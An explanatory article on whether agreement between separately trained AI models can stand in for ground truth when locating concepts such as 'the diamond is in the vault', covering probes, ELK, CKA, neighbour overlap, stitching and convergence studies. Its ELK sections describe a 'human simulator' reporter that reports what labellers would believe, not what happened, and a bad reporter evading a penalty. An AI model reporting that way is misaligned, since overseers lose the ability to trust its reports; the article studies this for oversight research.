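# Agreement between AI models as a substitute for ground truth in identifying concepts

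## What it means to find a concept inside a model, and why correctness is hard to check

Modern AI models are trained by a procedure that uses data to set the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Nobody picks those numbers by hand, so nobody can look up what any of them stands for. Interpretability researchers try to find out by searching a trained model's internal activity for concepts that people have words for, such as anger in a text or a bug in a program.

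Checking a claim to have found a concept inside a model requires a *ground truth*, an independent standard for judging whether the claim is right. Many of the most important concepts have no ground truth. One proposed substitute is agreement between models. The argument is that if models with different designs, trained separately on different data, represent a concept in similar ways, the concept is probably real and the researchers have probably found it. However, the models could instead share a bias that people may not have.

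### Representations, directions and probes

Most current models are neural networks, which process an input in a series of stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on the new list. The list that a layer produces for an input x is the input's *representation* at that layer. It is a vector, written h(x), and often has several thousand entries. The same input has a different representation at every layer, so anyone reporting a finding has to name the layer.

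A single entry of h(x) rarely corresponds to anything with a name, so researchers look for *directions*. A direction is a vector w with as many entries as h(x). Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results gives w·h(x), which measures how far the representation points in that direction. One way to find an "anger" direction is to average the representations of many angry texts and subtract the average for many calm texts. Another is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. A linear probe computes w·h(x) + b and outputs "yes" when the result is above zero. Training finds the w and b that best fit a set of labelled examples.

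*From Stories to Features* (2026) extracts vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, each with 2,000 stories, from three language models: Qwen3-8B at layer 22, Llama-3.1-8B at layer 14 and gemma-2-9b at layer 22. To test whether a vector depended on the particular stories used, the researchers split each pair's stories into four separate sets and extracted a vector from each. The four vectors pointed in similar directions for some pairs but not for others, and the pairs with similar vectors also tended to yield better classifiers from only a few stories.

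A *concept mapping* is a claim, such as "this direction at layer 22 stands for anger," that links part of a model's internal activity to a human concept.

### Three things "correct" could mean

Suppose a researcher claims that some direction in a model stands for "the diamond is in the vault". The claim is correct in the most obvious sense if the direction is accurate, meaning that it gives the right answer in every case, including untested ones.

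A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe can succeed on information that is present in a representation but that the rest of the model doesn't use. It can also succeed by luck, because a vector with thousands of entries has an enormous number of possible directions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites a proof that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activity and a target property grows as models get larger. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by changing the activity along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes to match. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets a demanding informal standard as part of its account of what a model "knows". Some feature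 of the computation must reliably track the fact in the world, and that correlation must be part of the reason the model performs well.

Correctness also depends on whether the variable is what people mean by the word. A model might track "hard, shiny object on the pedestal". That variable could influence the model's predictions and match "diamond" in every recorded case, but it would also match a glass copy placed there. Automatic naming makes such errors easy to miss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), whose library has more than 33,000 concepts named by a language model, warns that a language model will give a fluent name even to texts grouped by shared vocabulary, with no common subject, and that a second language model shown the same evidence may rate the name as coherent.

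Comparing the variable with human annotations afterwards helps only if the system happens to have kept the concepts separate. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) illustrates this with a standard exercise in which a system sees pictures of handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. If the system has separated all ten digits but swapped their names, using "4" for 8, for example, a researcher can rename them. But if it uses one symbol for two digits, renaming can't separate them.

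### When a system carves up the world its own way

In this literature, an *ontology* is the set of things and properties a system uses to describe the world. The question of what it means to find a concept inside a model rests on an older problem called *ontology identification*, the task of finding human concepts inside a system whose ontology may differ from the human one.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave an early statement of it. Imagine a machine that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined through the movement of atoms. Now replace its physics with quantum mechanics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. The goal no longer refers to anything in the machine's model.

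De Blanc's suggested repair was to match the old ontology to the new one by structure alone, ignoring the states' names. In the test case, a machine models its corridor as four cells, then switches to a model with five. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A search program looked for a pair of translation tables, one in each direction, that would let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, which preserved the goal "stand at the right end". It split the new middle cell almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the old corridor's two inner cells.

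De Blanc expected such a match to exist because both ontologies are models of the same reality. Each should resemble that reality, so they should resemble each other. This is a simple version of the argument from agreement. The corridor was an easy case, though, because the two models shared their sensors and actions and differed by one cell.

Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures, a point that *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Accurate predictions alone therefore don't show which concepts, if any, a model contains.

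### The vault

Christiano and colleagues, who cite de Blanc among their forerunners, devised the thought experiment that is now usually used to introduce the problem. An AI system protects a diamond by running a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good to them.

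Some plans lead to footage that looks good even though the diamond isn't safe. A thief might, for example, swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict that footage, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. Getting a model to output such facts is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. The natural approach is to attach a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The reporter is in effect a concept mapping that runs as a program. People can train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

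Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce, the *direct translator* and the *human simulator*. Suppose the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and converts its coordinates into one of the human options. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage. The two give the same answer on every training example, because people supplied the labels and got them right. Both therefore have the same training error, and the labels don't favour the translator. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces them.

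The obvious remedy is better labels, and the report considers several ways to get them. The people who plan the break-ins could do the labelling, or AI assistants could teach the labellers more about the world. For each scheme, the report describes a new bad reporter that simulates the better-informed labeller and fails only where that labeller would. The most radical scheme, in which people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, fails because that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", a problem called ontology identification. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's note announcing the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

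No one knows how much an AI's concepts might differ from human ones. An AI could reason about atoms where people see solid objects, or forecast politics from principles of mass behaviour that don't refer to individuals. Christiano and colleagues worried most about a messier mismatch, in which people would not recognise the AI's internal structures as abstractions at all. They were looking for methods that work even in the worst case, and they acknowledged that language models may work mostly with human concepts.

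### Two directions and a thousand labels

A toy numerical example shows how labels can fail to distinguish between two candidate directions for a concept. The predictor's representation has only two entries. The entry *a* is +1 when the diamond is in the vault and −1 when it is gone. The entry *c* is +1 when the footage would convince a viewer that the diamond is there, and −1 otherwise. The candidate directions for "the diamond is in the vault" are T = (1, 0), which reads off *a*, and S = (0, 1), which reads off *c*. People label 1,000 clear cases. Another 50 cases are thefts too skilful for any viewer to detect.

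| Cases | *a* | *c* | Human label | T outputs | S outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, diamond in plain view | +1 | +1 | in vault | in vault | in vault |
| 400, obvious theft | −1 | −1 | gone | gone | gone |
| 50, undetectable theft | −1 | +1 | no reliable label | gone | in vault |

T and S both score 1,000 out of 1,000. So does every direction (p, q) with p + q above zero, because *a* equals *c* in all the labelled cases, which makes the output (p + q)*a*. If 1,000 random cases show no disagreement, a common rule of thumb puts the true rate of disagreement below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the kind of case people can label. T and S disagree on all 50 undetectable thefts, and another million labels of the same kind would not reveal this.

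The direction that training picks depends on the scale at which the predictor stores each variable, which has nothing to do with what the labellers meant by "diamond". One common method places the boundary between "yes" and "no" as far as possible from the examples on either side. Here it yields p = q, a blend of T and S that outputs exactly zero on an undetectable theft. If the predictor instead stores *c* at twice the scale, so that the representation is (*a*, 2*c*), the same method gives weights in the ratio 1 to 2. The output on an undetectable theft is then 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 3, a confident "in vault".

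Intervention does not solve the problem, because the predictor plausibly uses both variables. It uses *c* because it has to output the footage, and *a* because the diamond's location affects what later footage will show. Altering either one would therefore change the predictions. Labelling errors can also make S look better than T. If ten of the 1,000 cases were thefts that fooled the labellers, S would still score 1,000 and T would drop to 990.

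*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It represents training as a causal graph that includes the AI's answers, the evaluator's judgement and the reward. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, any training method that selects only on performance can still produce an imitator. In the paper's example, an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or faulty. Even when every label is right, "predict whether the code works" and "predict the engineer's verdict" fit the data equally well, but they give different answers for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

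The second result is that the imitator may emerge, with no estimate of how often. It also rests on the generous assumption that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables. Friedl and colleagues thus set ontology mismatch aside, so the difficulty arises even if the AI has a concept of "diamond". Their theorem covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. A method that draws on the system's internal activity might have grounds to prefer one candidate to another.

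### Letting other models decide

Agreement between models offers evidence of that internal kind. *Agreement* means similarity between the representations of two or more models, on a stated measure. *Convergence* means that this similarity grows as models get larger or better. Much of the current interest comes from the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 claim that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) paraphrases the hypothesis as convergence toward a "ground truth" representation of the world. If what models share is the truth, it is tempting for a researcher who has no correct answers to check against to use a second model instead. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) extends the vocabulary from whole representations to individual features, which it matches across models and remarks that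 one might call "platonic".

A computer can calculate agreement without any human labels, and as easily on the 50 undetectable thefts as on the 1,000 clear cases, since nobody has to know what happened in them. The method also scales to many models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scores the internal dimensions of 162 vision models by how universal they are. When the researchers recomputed the scores 1,000 times with random subsets of 32 models, the resulting rankings of models by overall universality had a median correlation of 0.97 with the full ranking. When they scored each model's dimensions using only models from other design families, the correlation with the original scores was still 0.83. The scores therefore seem not to depend much on which models are in the pool. However, resampling models cannot show whether a universal dimension matches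 what people mean by a word.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the predicted footage, so it will work with almost any predictor that produces footage, whereas a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor's internal bookkeeping. The group soon found a way for a bad reporter to evade the penalty, but this difference between the two reporters remains, and it is a problem for the agreement proposal, which treats being widely shared as a good sign. The two ideas do not flatly contradict each other, because a comparison between models can allow for differences in bookkeeping. Still, in the toy example any model that predicts the footage well has to carry something like *c*, so such models will agree on *c* almost automatically.

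Written out in full, the argument for trusting agreement has four premises:

1. Models agree. Separately trained models, with different data and designs, represent the same inputs in similar ways.
2. The agreement singles out individual concepts. It is specific enough to match a particular variable in one model with a particular variable in another, and to exclude rival candidates.
3. The structure of the world explains the agreement, rather than something else that the models have in common.
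4. People's concepts follow the same structure.

When separately trained models agree on the variable for a concept, the concept mapping is correct, in the sense that the variable is what people mean by the word.

The first premise can be true even if the second is false. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the existing evidence for convergence consists almost entirely of aggregate scores, which summarize similarity over a whole dataset. Two models could have a high score and still differ on the diamond. They could also each contain both *a* and *c*, in which case their agreement gives no reason to choose T over S.

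Some alternatives to the third premise are easy to overlook, including shared training data and shared *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learner to one solution over others that fit its data equally well. The test materials can also produce agreement. In *From Stories to Features*, the three language models largely agree on which pairs of opposites give reproducible vectors. But simple statistics of the stories, computed without any model, also predict which pairs those are. One such statistic is how much vocabulary the two sides of a pair share. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the stories, which were the same for all three models.

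The fourth premise extends the claim to people. Without it, the other three would show only that models share concepts with one another. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) depicts the idea behind this premise by treating images, text and brain activity as three projections of one underlying reality. Wentworth and Lorell add an argument from how children learn words. A child learns a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to identify its meaning from scratch, so nearly all the narrowing of possible meanings must happen before the child hears the word. This is consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide variety of minds would settle on the same concepts, but it is equally consistent with a bias that all humans share and machines lack.

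## How similarity between two models' representations is measured

Testing whether separately trained models represent the same inputs in similar ways requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the order of the entries in each model's vectors. The order that training produces is arbitrary, because reordering a layer's entries, and the next layer's connections to match, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Comparing two models' vectors for the same input entry by entry therefore fails. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that connecting one network's early layers directly to another's later layers fails even when the networks differ only in this ordering.

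Reordering the entries of a representation is the simplest of many changes that can leave a model's behaviour the same. A typical next layer multiplies the representation h by a matrix of weights W. Replacing h with hA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the product hW unchanged, so infinitely many sets of coordinates give the same behaviour. Two models can also differ in *width*, the number of entries in a representation, in which case their entries can't be matched one to one.

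### The kernel

The usual solution is to compare relations between items instead of coordinates. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, took this approach, which neuroscientists already used to compare brain areas. A researcher gives both models the same n items, measures how similar each model makes every item to every other, and then compares the two sets of similarities. The similarity of items i and j is usually the dot product of their representations:

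K(i, j) = h(xᵢ)·h(xⱼ)

The function K is the model's *kernel*. Its values form an n × n table regardless of the model's width, so models whose representations have 1,000 and 4,000 entries yield tables of the same size.

Rotating a representation can change every coordinate, but it changes no dot product. Rotation here includes reflecting the representation or reordering its entries. In the vault example, one model might store (*a*, *c*), where *a* tracks the diamond and *c* tracks how convincing the footage looks. Another might store ((*a* + *c*)/√2, (*a* − *c*)/√2). An undetectable theft is (−1, 1) in the first model and about (0, −1.41) in the second, but the two kernels are identical.

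The models can take different kinds of input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and treated each photograph and its caption as one item.

### Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap

Huh and colleagues chose a measure that uses only part of the kernel. For each item i, take the k items closest to it in model A, written N_A(i), and the k closest in model B, written N_B(i). *Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

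overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose there are six items, k = 2, and each representation is a single number, so every item is a point on a line. Model A arranges the items by kind, and model B arranges them roughly by size.

| Item | Position in A | Neighbours in A | Position in B | Neighbours in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | dog, horse | 0 | dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | cat, horse | 2 | cat, horse | 2 |
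| Horse | 3 | dog, cat | 5 | car, dog | 1 |
| Car | 10 | van, lorry | 7 | horse, van | 1 |
| Van | 11 | car, lorry | 10 | car, horse | 1 |
| Lorry | 13 | van, car | 16 | van, car | 2 |

The models share 9 of a possible 12 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.75. If B's arrangement had nothing to do with A's, the expected overlap would be 0.4, because each of an item's two neighbours in B could equally be any of the other five items, two of which are its neighbours in A. In general, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1). With the k = 10 and 1,024 image–caption pairs that Huh and colleagues used, it is about 0.01.

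Overlap depends only on which items are in each neighbour set. Rotating or scaling a model's representations doesn't change it, and neither does reordering the neighbours within a set. Moving the lorry in model B from 16 to 1,000 changes none of the neighbour sets, so the score stays at 0.75. Huh and colleagues considered this insensitivity to exact distances an advantage, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

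The overlap score depends on the number of items, n. Adding items gives each one closer neighbours, so comparing the same number of neighbours, k, tests finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) therefore distinguishes a version with fixed k from one in which k can vary as the collection grows. An overlap score means little without both k and n.

### Centred kernel alignment

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the whole table. Put model A's representations of the n items in the rows of a matrix X, and model B's in the rows of Y. Then centre both matrices by subtracting each column's average from that column. The most common version, linear CKA, is

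CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator adds up the squared associations between every entry of one model and every entry of the other. The same number comes from treating the two centred kernel tables as long vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them, a reading that *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no entry of one model correlates with any entry of the other.

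When each representation has one entry, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions. For the six items, it is 0.86. Moving the lorry to 1,000 in model B lowers it to 0.34 but does not change the neighbour overlap.

CKA doesn't change when a representation is rotated or uniformly scaled, but it does change when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues considered this sensitivity to stretching desirable. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent entries as there are items. They also argued that the relative size of directions carries information, since networks trained from different random starting points tend to have similar dominant directions.

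This sensitivity has a drawback. Bansal and colleagues note that adding 1,000 entries of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, even though all the useful information is still there. Duplicating some of the entries can also change the score, according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026).

CKA is the stricter of the two measures in that a CKA of exactly 1 guarantees identical neighbour sets, because the two models' distances then match up to a common scale. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that distorting distances while preserving their order can leave every neighbour set intact and still bring CKA close to zero. Two studies using different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models without either having made an error.

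### Model stitching

A third method tests whether one network can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it for image-recognition networks in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). The researcher runs an input through the first l layers of network B, passes the result through a simple learned map s, and feeds the output of s into the remaining layers of network A. Training changes only s. If the combined network performs nearly as well as A, B's representation contains what A's later layers need, in a form that a simple map can convert. Bansal and colleagues call the increase in error over A the *stitching penalty*.

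The map has to be simple, typically linear, because a powerful one could learn the task itself and make any two networks look compatible. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one and confirmed that the penalty was high. The result still depends on which maps the researcher allows. For one small image network, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that unrestricted linear maps with an offset almost restored the original accuracy, while maps forced through fewer dimensions did significantly worse. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) fits the map in two ways, either by matching the activity that the receiving network's own layers would have produced or by training directly on the task.

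Stitching differs from the kernel measures in that a good map can discard noise entries, so they don't affect the score, but it can also discard real information that the task doesn't require. The score depends on the direction of stitching, because B's layers may work well for A when A's don't work well for B. A penalty of three percentage points of accuracy is easy to interpret, whereas Bansal and colleagues find it hard to say what separates a CKA of 0.9 from one of 0.8. However, stitching requires extra training for each comparison, and Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that a low penalty does not always mean that the representations match.

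### How scores rise without real agreement

The chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on k and n, while that of CKA depends on the models and can be very high.

Suppose two models have nothing in common. Each assigns n items random vectors of width d, with every entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. An item's dot product with itself is about d. Its dot product with another item is positive or negative at random, with a typical size of √d. The n diagonal cells of each kernel table therefore contribute about nd² to the sum of squares, and the roughly n² other cells contribute about n²d. When CKA multiplies the two tables cell by cell, the products off the diagonal average out to zero because the models are unrelated. The diagonal products are all positive and add up to about nd². Dividing by the total gives

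CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

Two sets of pure noise score about 0.5 when there are as many entries per item as there are items, and about 0.89 when there are eight times as many. All the apparent agreement arises because, in both models, each item resembles itself more than it resembles any other item.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a more exact formula from earlier statistical work, which gives d/(n + d + 1) for equal widths. Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with recordings of magnetic activity in the brains of people looking at pictures. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures did not change the ordinary CKA score. A *debiased* version of CKA, which removes the diagonal's contribution, correctly gave zero for the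 shuffled data. It also gave about zero for the unshuffled data, so the ordinary score had reflected no detectable response to the individual pictures.

Real representations inflate CKA less than random vectors of the same width, because most of their variation usually lies in relatively few directions. Shi and colleagues give the exact average of CKA over all random pairings of the items, which is the chance level. It equals the geometric mean of the two representations' effective dimensions, divided by n − 1, where n is the number of items. Effective dimension counts directions, weighted by how much the items vary along them. Two representations with 4,096 entries each but effective dimensions of 20 have a chance level of only about 0.02 on 1,024 items. Width alone is thus a poor guide to how much of a CKA score is inflation, and layers of the same model can have quite different chance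 levels.

Depth also inflates scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should correspond to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that if chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant. Going from 2 layers per model to 128 raises M from 4 to 16,384 and multiplies the largest possible inflation by √7, or about 2.6. The real inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have similar scores, so they aren't separate attempts.

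Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so raw similarity scores can rise with model size even if the larger models have no more in common than the smaller ones.

### The permutation test

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test, which measures the chance level instead of deriving it from a formula:

1. Compute the score s that the study will report, including the search for the best pair of layers if there is one.
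2. Shuffle the items in model B, so that A's cat lines up with, say, B's van. Use the same shuffle for every layer of B.
3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way, including any search over layers. Repeat with new shuffles, for example 200 times.
4. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5 per cent.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

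Shuffling breaks the correspondence between the models' items but preserves everything else, including each model's width, depth and internal geometry, so the shuffled scores include any inflation these cause. The correction reduces a raw score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.52 to about 0.06, and leaves a perfect score at 1. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because picking the highest of many scores still inflates the result.

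The six-item example is small enough to check all 720 possible shuffles. The average overlap is 0.4, as the formula requires, but 72 of the shuffles reach 0.75. Unrelated arrangements would therefore reach 0.75 one time in ten, and the score's calibrated value is zero even though it looked well above chance. This happens because model A's neighbour sets form two groups of three. Any shuffle that keeps the groups together gives the same score as no shuffle, so even two identical copies of model A would fail the test with these six items.

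The test guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent if the items are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. Groups of related items, such as several photographs of one object, break that assumption, so the researcher has to restrict the shuffles to those that preserve the groups.

Calibrated scores are also hard to compare across model sizes. Shi and colleagues found that when a study reports the best pair of layers, the CKA threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the most real agreement. If the raw maximum rises from 0.40 in small models to 0.50 in large ones while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.17. A trend in calibrated scores can therefore disappear or reverse because one layer became more varied, which matters for the dispute over whether models are converging.

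### What a score means

A score well above chance shows that two models share some relations between the test items. Neighbour overlap measures how far the models agree on which items are closest to each other, and CKA measures how far they agree on the overall pattern of similarities. Stitching measures how well the information needed for the task carries over from one model to the other.

None of these relations has to involve the concept a researcher cares about. Suppose one model of the vault stores only *a*, whether the diamond is present, and another stores only *c*, whether it convincingly appears to be. On the 1,000 clear cases, *a* and *c* are always equal, so the CKA between the models is exactly 1. Adding the 50 undetectable thefts lowers it only to 0.82. *Contravariance Theory* notes that a score from a finite sample establishes similarity only on the sampled items, unless they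 are rich enough to determine it on the rest.

Better sampling would expose that difference, but it would not show what any part of a representation means. Each score is a single number for a whole representation, and rotating the representation moves *a* to a different direction without changing the kernel. A perfect score also does not imply that the concept is present. Two copies of the model that stores only *c* agree completely on every set of items, but neither records where the diamond is.

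## What experiments have found about convergence

Researchers have tested whether separately trained models represent the same inputs in similar ways, most thoroughly in image and text models. These models agree well above chance, but how closely they agree depends on how fine a distinction the test makes and how different the models are.

### From stitching to the Platonic representation hypothesis

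The early evidence came from joining networks together, a method called stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to one trained on photographs of places. According to Huh and colleagues' summary of the study, the combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

Bansal and colleagues considered two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every trained network's internals are incompatible with those of all the others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks have roughly the same internals. The stitching results favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. When two networks had the same architecture but only one was trained with labels, replacing one's early layers with the other's added at most about 5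 percentage points of error. Early layers from a network trained on more data even improved a weaker network. CKA scores for networks trained with and without labels were less consistent, ranging from 0.35 to 0.9.

Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which is that successful networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives, on different data and different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Training data correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models recover more and more of the world that casts them.

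In the first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. They grouped the models by performance on a standard set of visual tasks, then measured neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. The most capable models had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied much more.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. This result is more surprising than the first, because the language models had been trained only on text and the vision models in the main comparison only on images.

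However, the overlap reached only about 0.16. With k = 10, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this score and a perfect 1 was noise or a sign of major differences. They expected some gap, since a caption omits much of what is in a photograph and a photograph can't show a belief in free speech. In their tests, more detailed captions gave higher scores. They also limited the hypothesis to systems that have to do many tasks well. A system built only to predict protein structures might have little in common with one that steers a car.

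### How high is 0.16?

The score of 0.16 is easier to interpret alongside scores for other pairs of models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the Wikipedia images and captions. The best match between layers of a vision model and a language model was 0.143, while two vision models reached 0.538 and two language models reached about 0.5. Even models with the same kind of input therefore share only about half their neighbours, and 0.16 is roughly a third of that practical ceiling.

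The Wikipedia captions are short and often say little about the image. On two datasets with captions that people wrote to describe the pictures, overlap between vision and language models rose above 0.3. That was higher than the overlap between the image and text sides of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two systems trained to match images with captions. A newer system of the same type, though, scored higher than the separately trained models.

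Herbst and colleagues also found that the agreement appears mainly in the models' later layers, though it is never strongest in the last one. About 100 dimensions capture most of it, while the language models have between 1,536 and 5,120. Most of a language model's representation therefore contributes little to its agreement with vision models.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

A similarity score that rises as models improve is stronger evidence for convergence than a high score alone. Gröger and colleagues used their permutation test to measure how much of the rise remains after correcting for width and depth. For 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, they used the same 1,024 Wikipedia items to calculate how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability.

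Calibration reduced the correlation for CKA from 0.86 to 0.45. It also reduced the correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, from 0.89 to 0.39. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Results for video models were similar. Their calibrated neighbour overlap with language models rose with scale, provided the video model was large enough, while calibrated CKA showed no trend.

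Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on an overall geometry. They named this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*. The models did not agree on how far apart neighbouring items are. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no similarity after calibration.

The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, since any two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours. The experiment doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis. It still found a correlation of 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues describe the result as little evidence for global convergence. Their language models came from three families released by 2023, so newer ones weren't directly tested.

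### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Checking whether two models pick the same ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is a loose test. Suppose 1 per cent of photographs show cars. A collection of 1,000 then has ten cars, and any two models that group cars together will pick those ten as the neighbours of another car, giving an overlap of 1. A collection of a million has 10,000 cars. A vision model might now pick ten in the same pose, and a language model ten whose captions mention the same make. If pose and make are unrelated, the expected overlap falls to 10/10,000, or 0.001, even though neither model has changed. If the number of neighbours, k, also grows a thousandfold, to 10,000, both models again pick all the cars and the overlap returns to 1.

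*Back into Plato's Cave* found that when a fixed number of nearest neighbours is compared, two models agree less as the collection being searched grows. The queries were the same 1,024 Wikipedia items throughout. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap between their 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10) fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap stayed stable when k was always 1 per cent of the collection.

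The 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for a collection of that size. But two models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance isn't enough to establish convergence. Many of the remaining matches in the largest collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

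To check whether the test simply becomes too hard for any pair of models as the collection grows, the researchers compared models that take the same kind of input. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes chose the same single nearest neighbour (k = 1) for about 60 per cent of items, whether the collection held a thousand items or a million. Two DINOv2 models did so for between 35 and 45 per cent. Overlap at k = 1 fell by at most a factor of two within one kind of input but by a factor of 50 between vision and language, so general difficulty does not explain the drop. New descriptions of about 500 words per image raised the scores, but they still dropped as the collection grew, which indicates that poor captions were not the main cause either.

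A second set of experiments used ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted into classes. The researchers ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlated the two rankings, instead of counting neighbours. The correlation was about 0.82 for two vision models from different families and about 0.95 for two from the same family. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between vision models. Scores rose with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off.

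*Back into Plato's Cave* interprets this as agreement on broad categories with different organization inside them. The evidence from growing collections fits that interpretation well, but the ImageNet results fit it less well. When the researchers reduced each class to its average and compared only the layout of the classes, vision and language models reached 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 reached by the weakest pair of vision models. When they ranked only pairs within the same class, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models. Relative to vision models, then, vision and language models agree about as well inside categories as between them, so they share some structure below the category level. However, they don't agree closely enough to pick out the same few items from a large collection.

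### Do better models still agree more?

The collection's size also affects the trend that gave rise to the hypothesis. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that stronger language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when the collection had a million items and k was 10. The trend returned when k was 1 per cent of the collection. So the original trend shows growing agreement at a coarse level.

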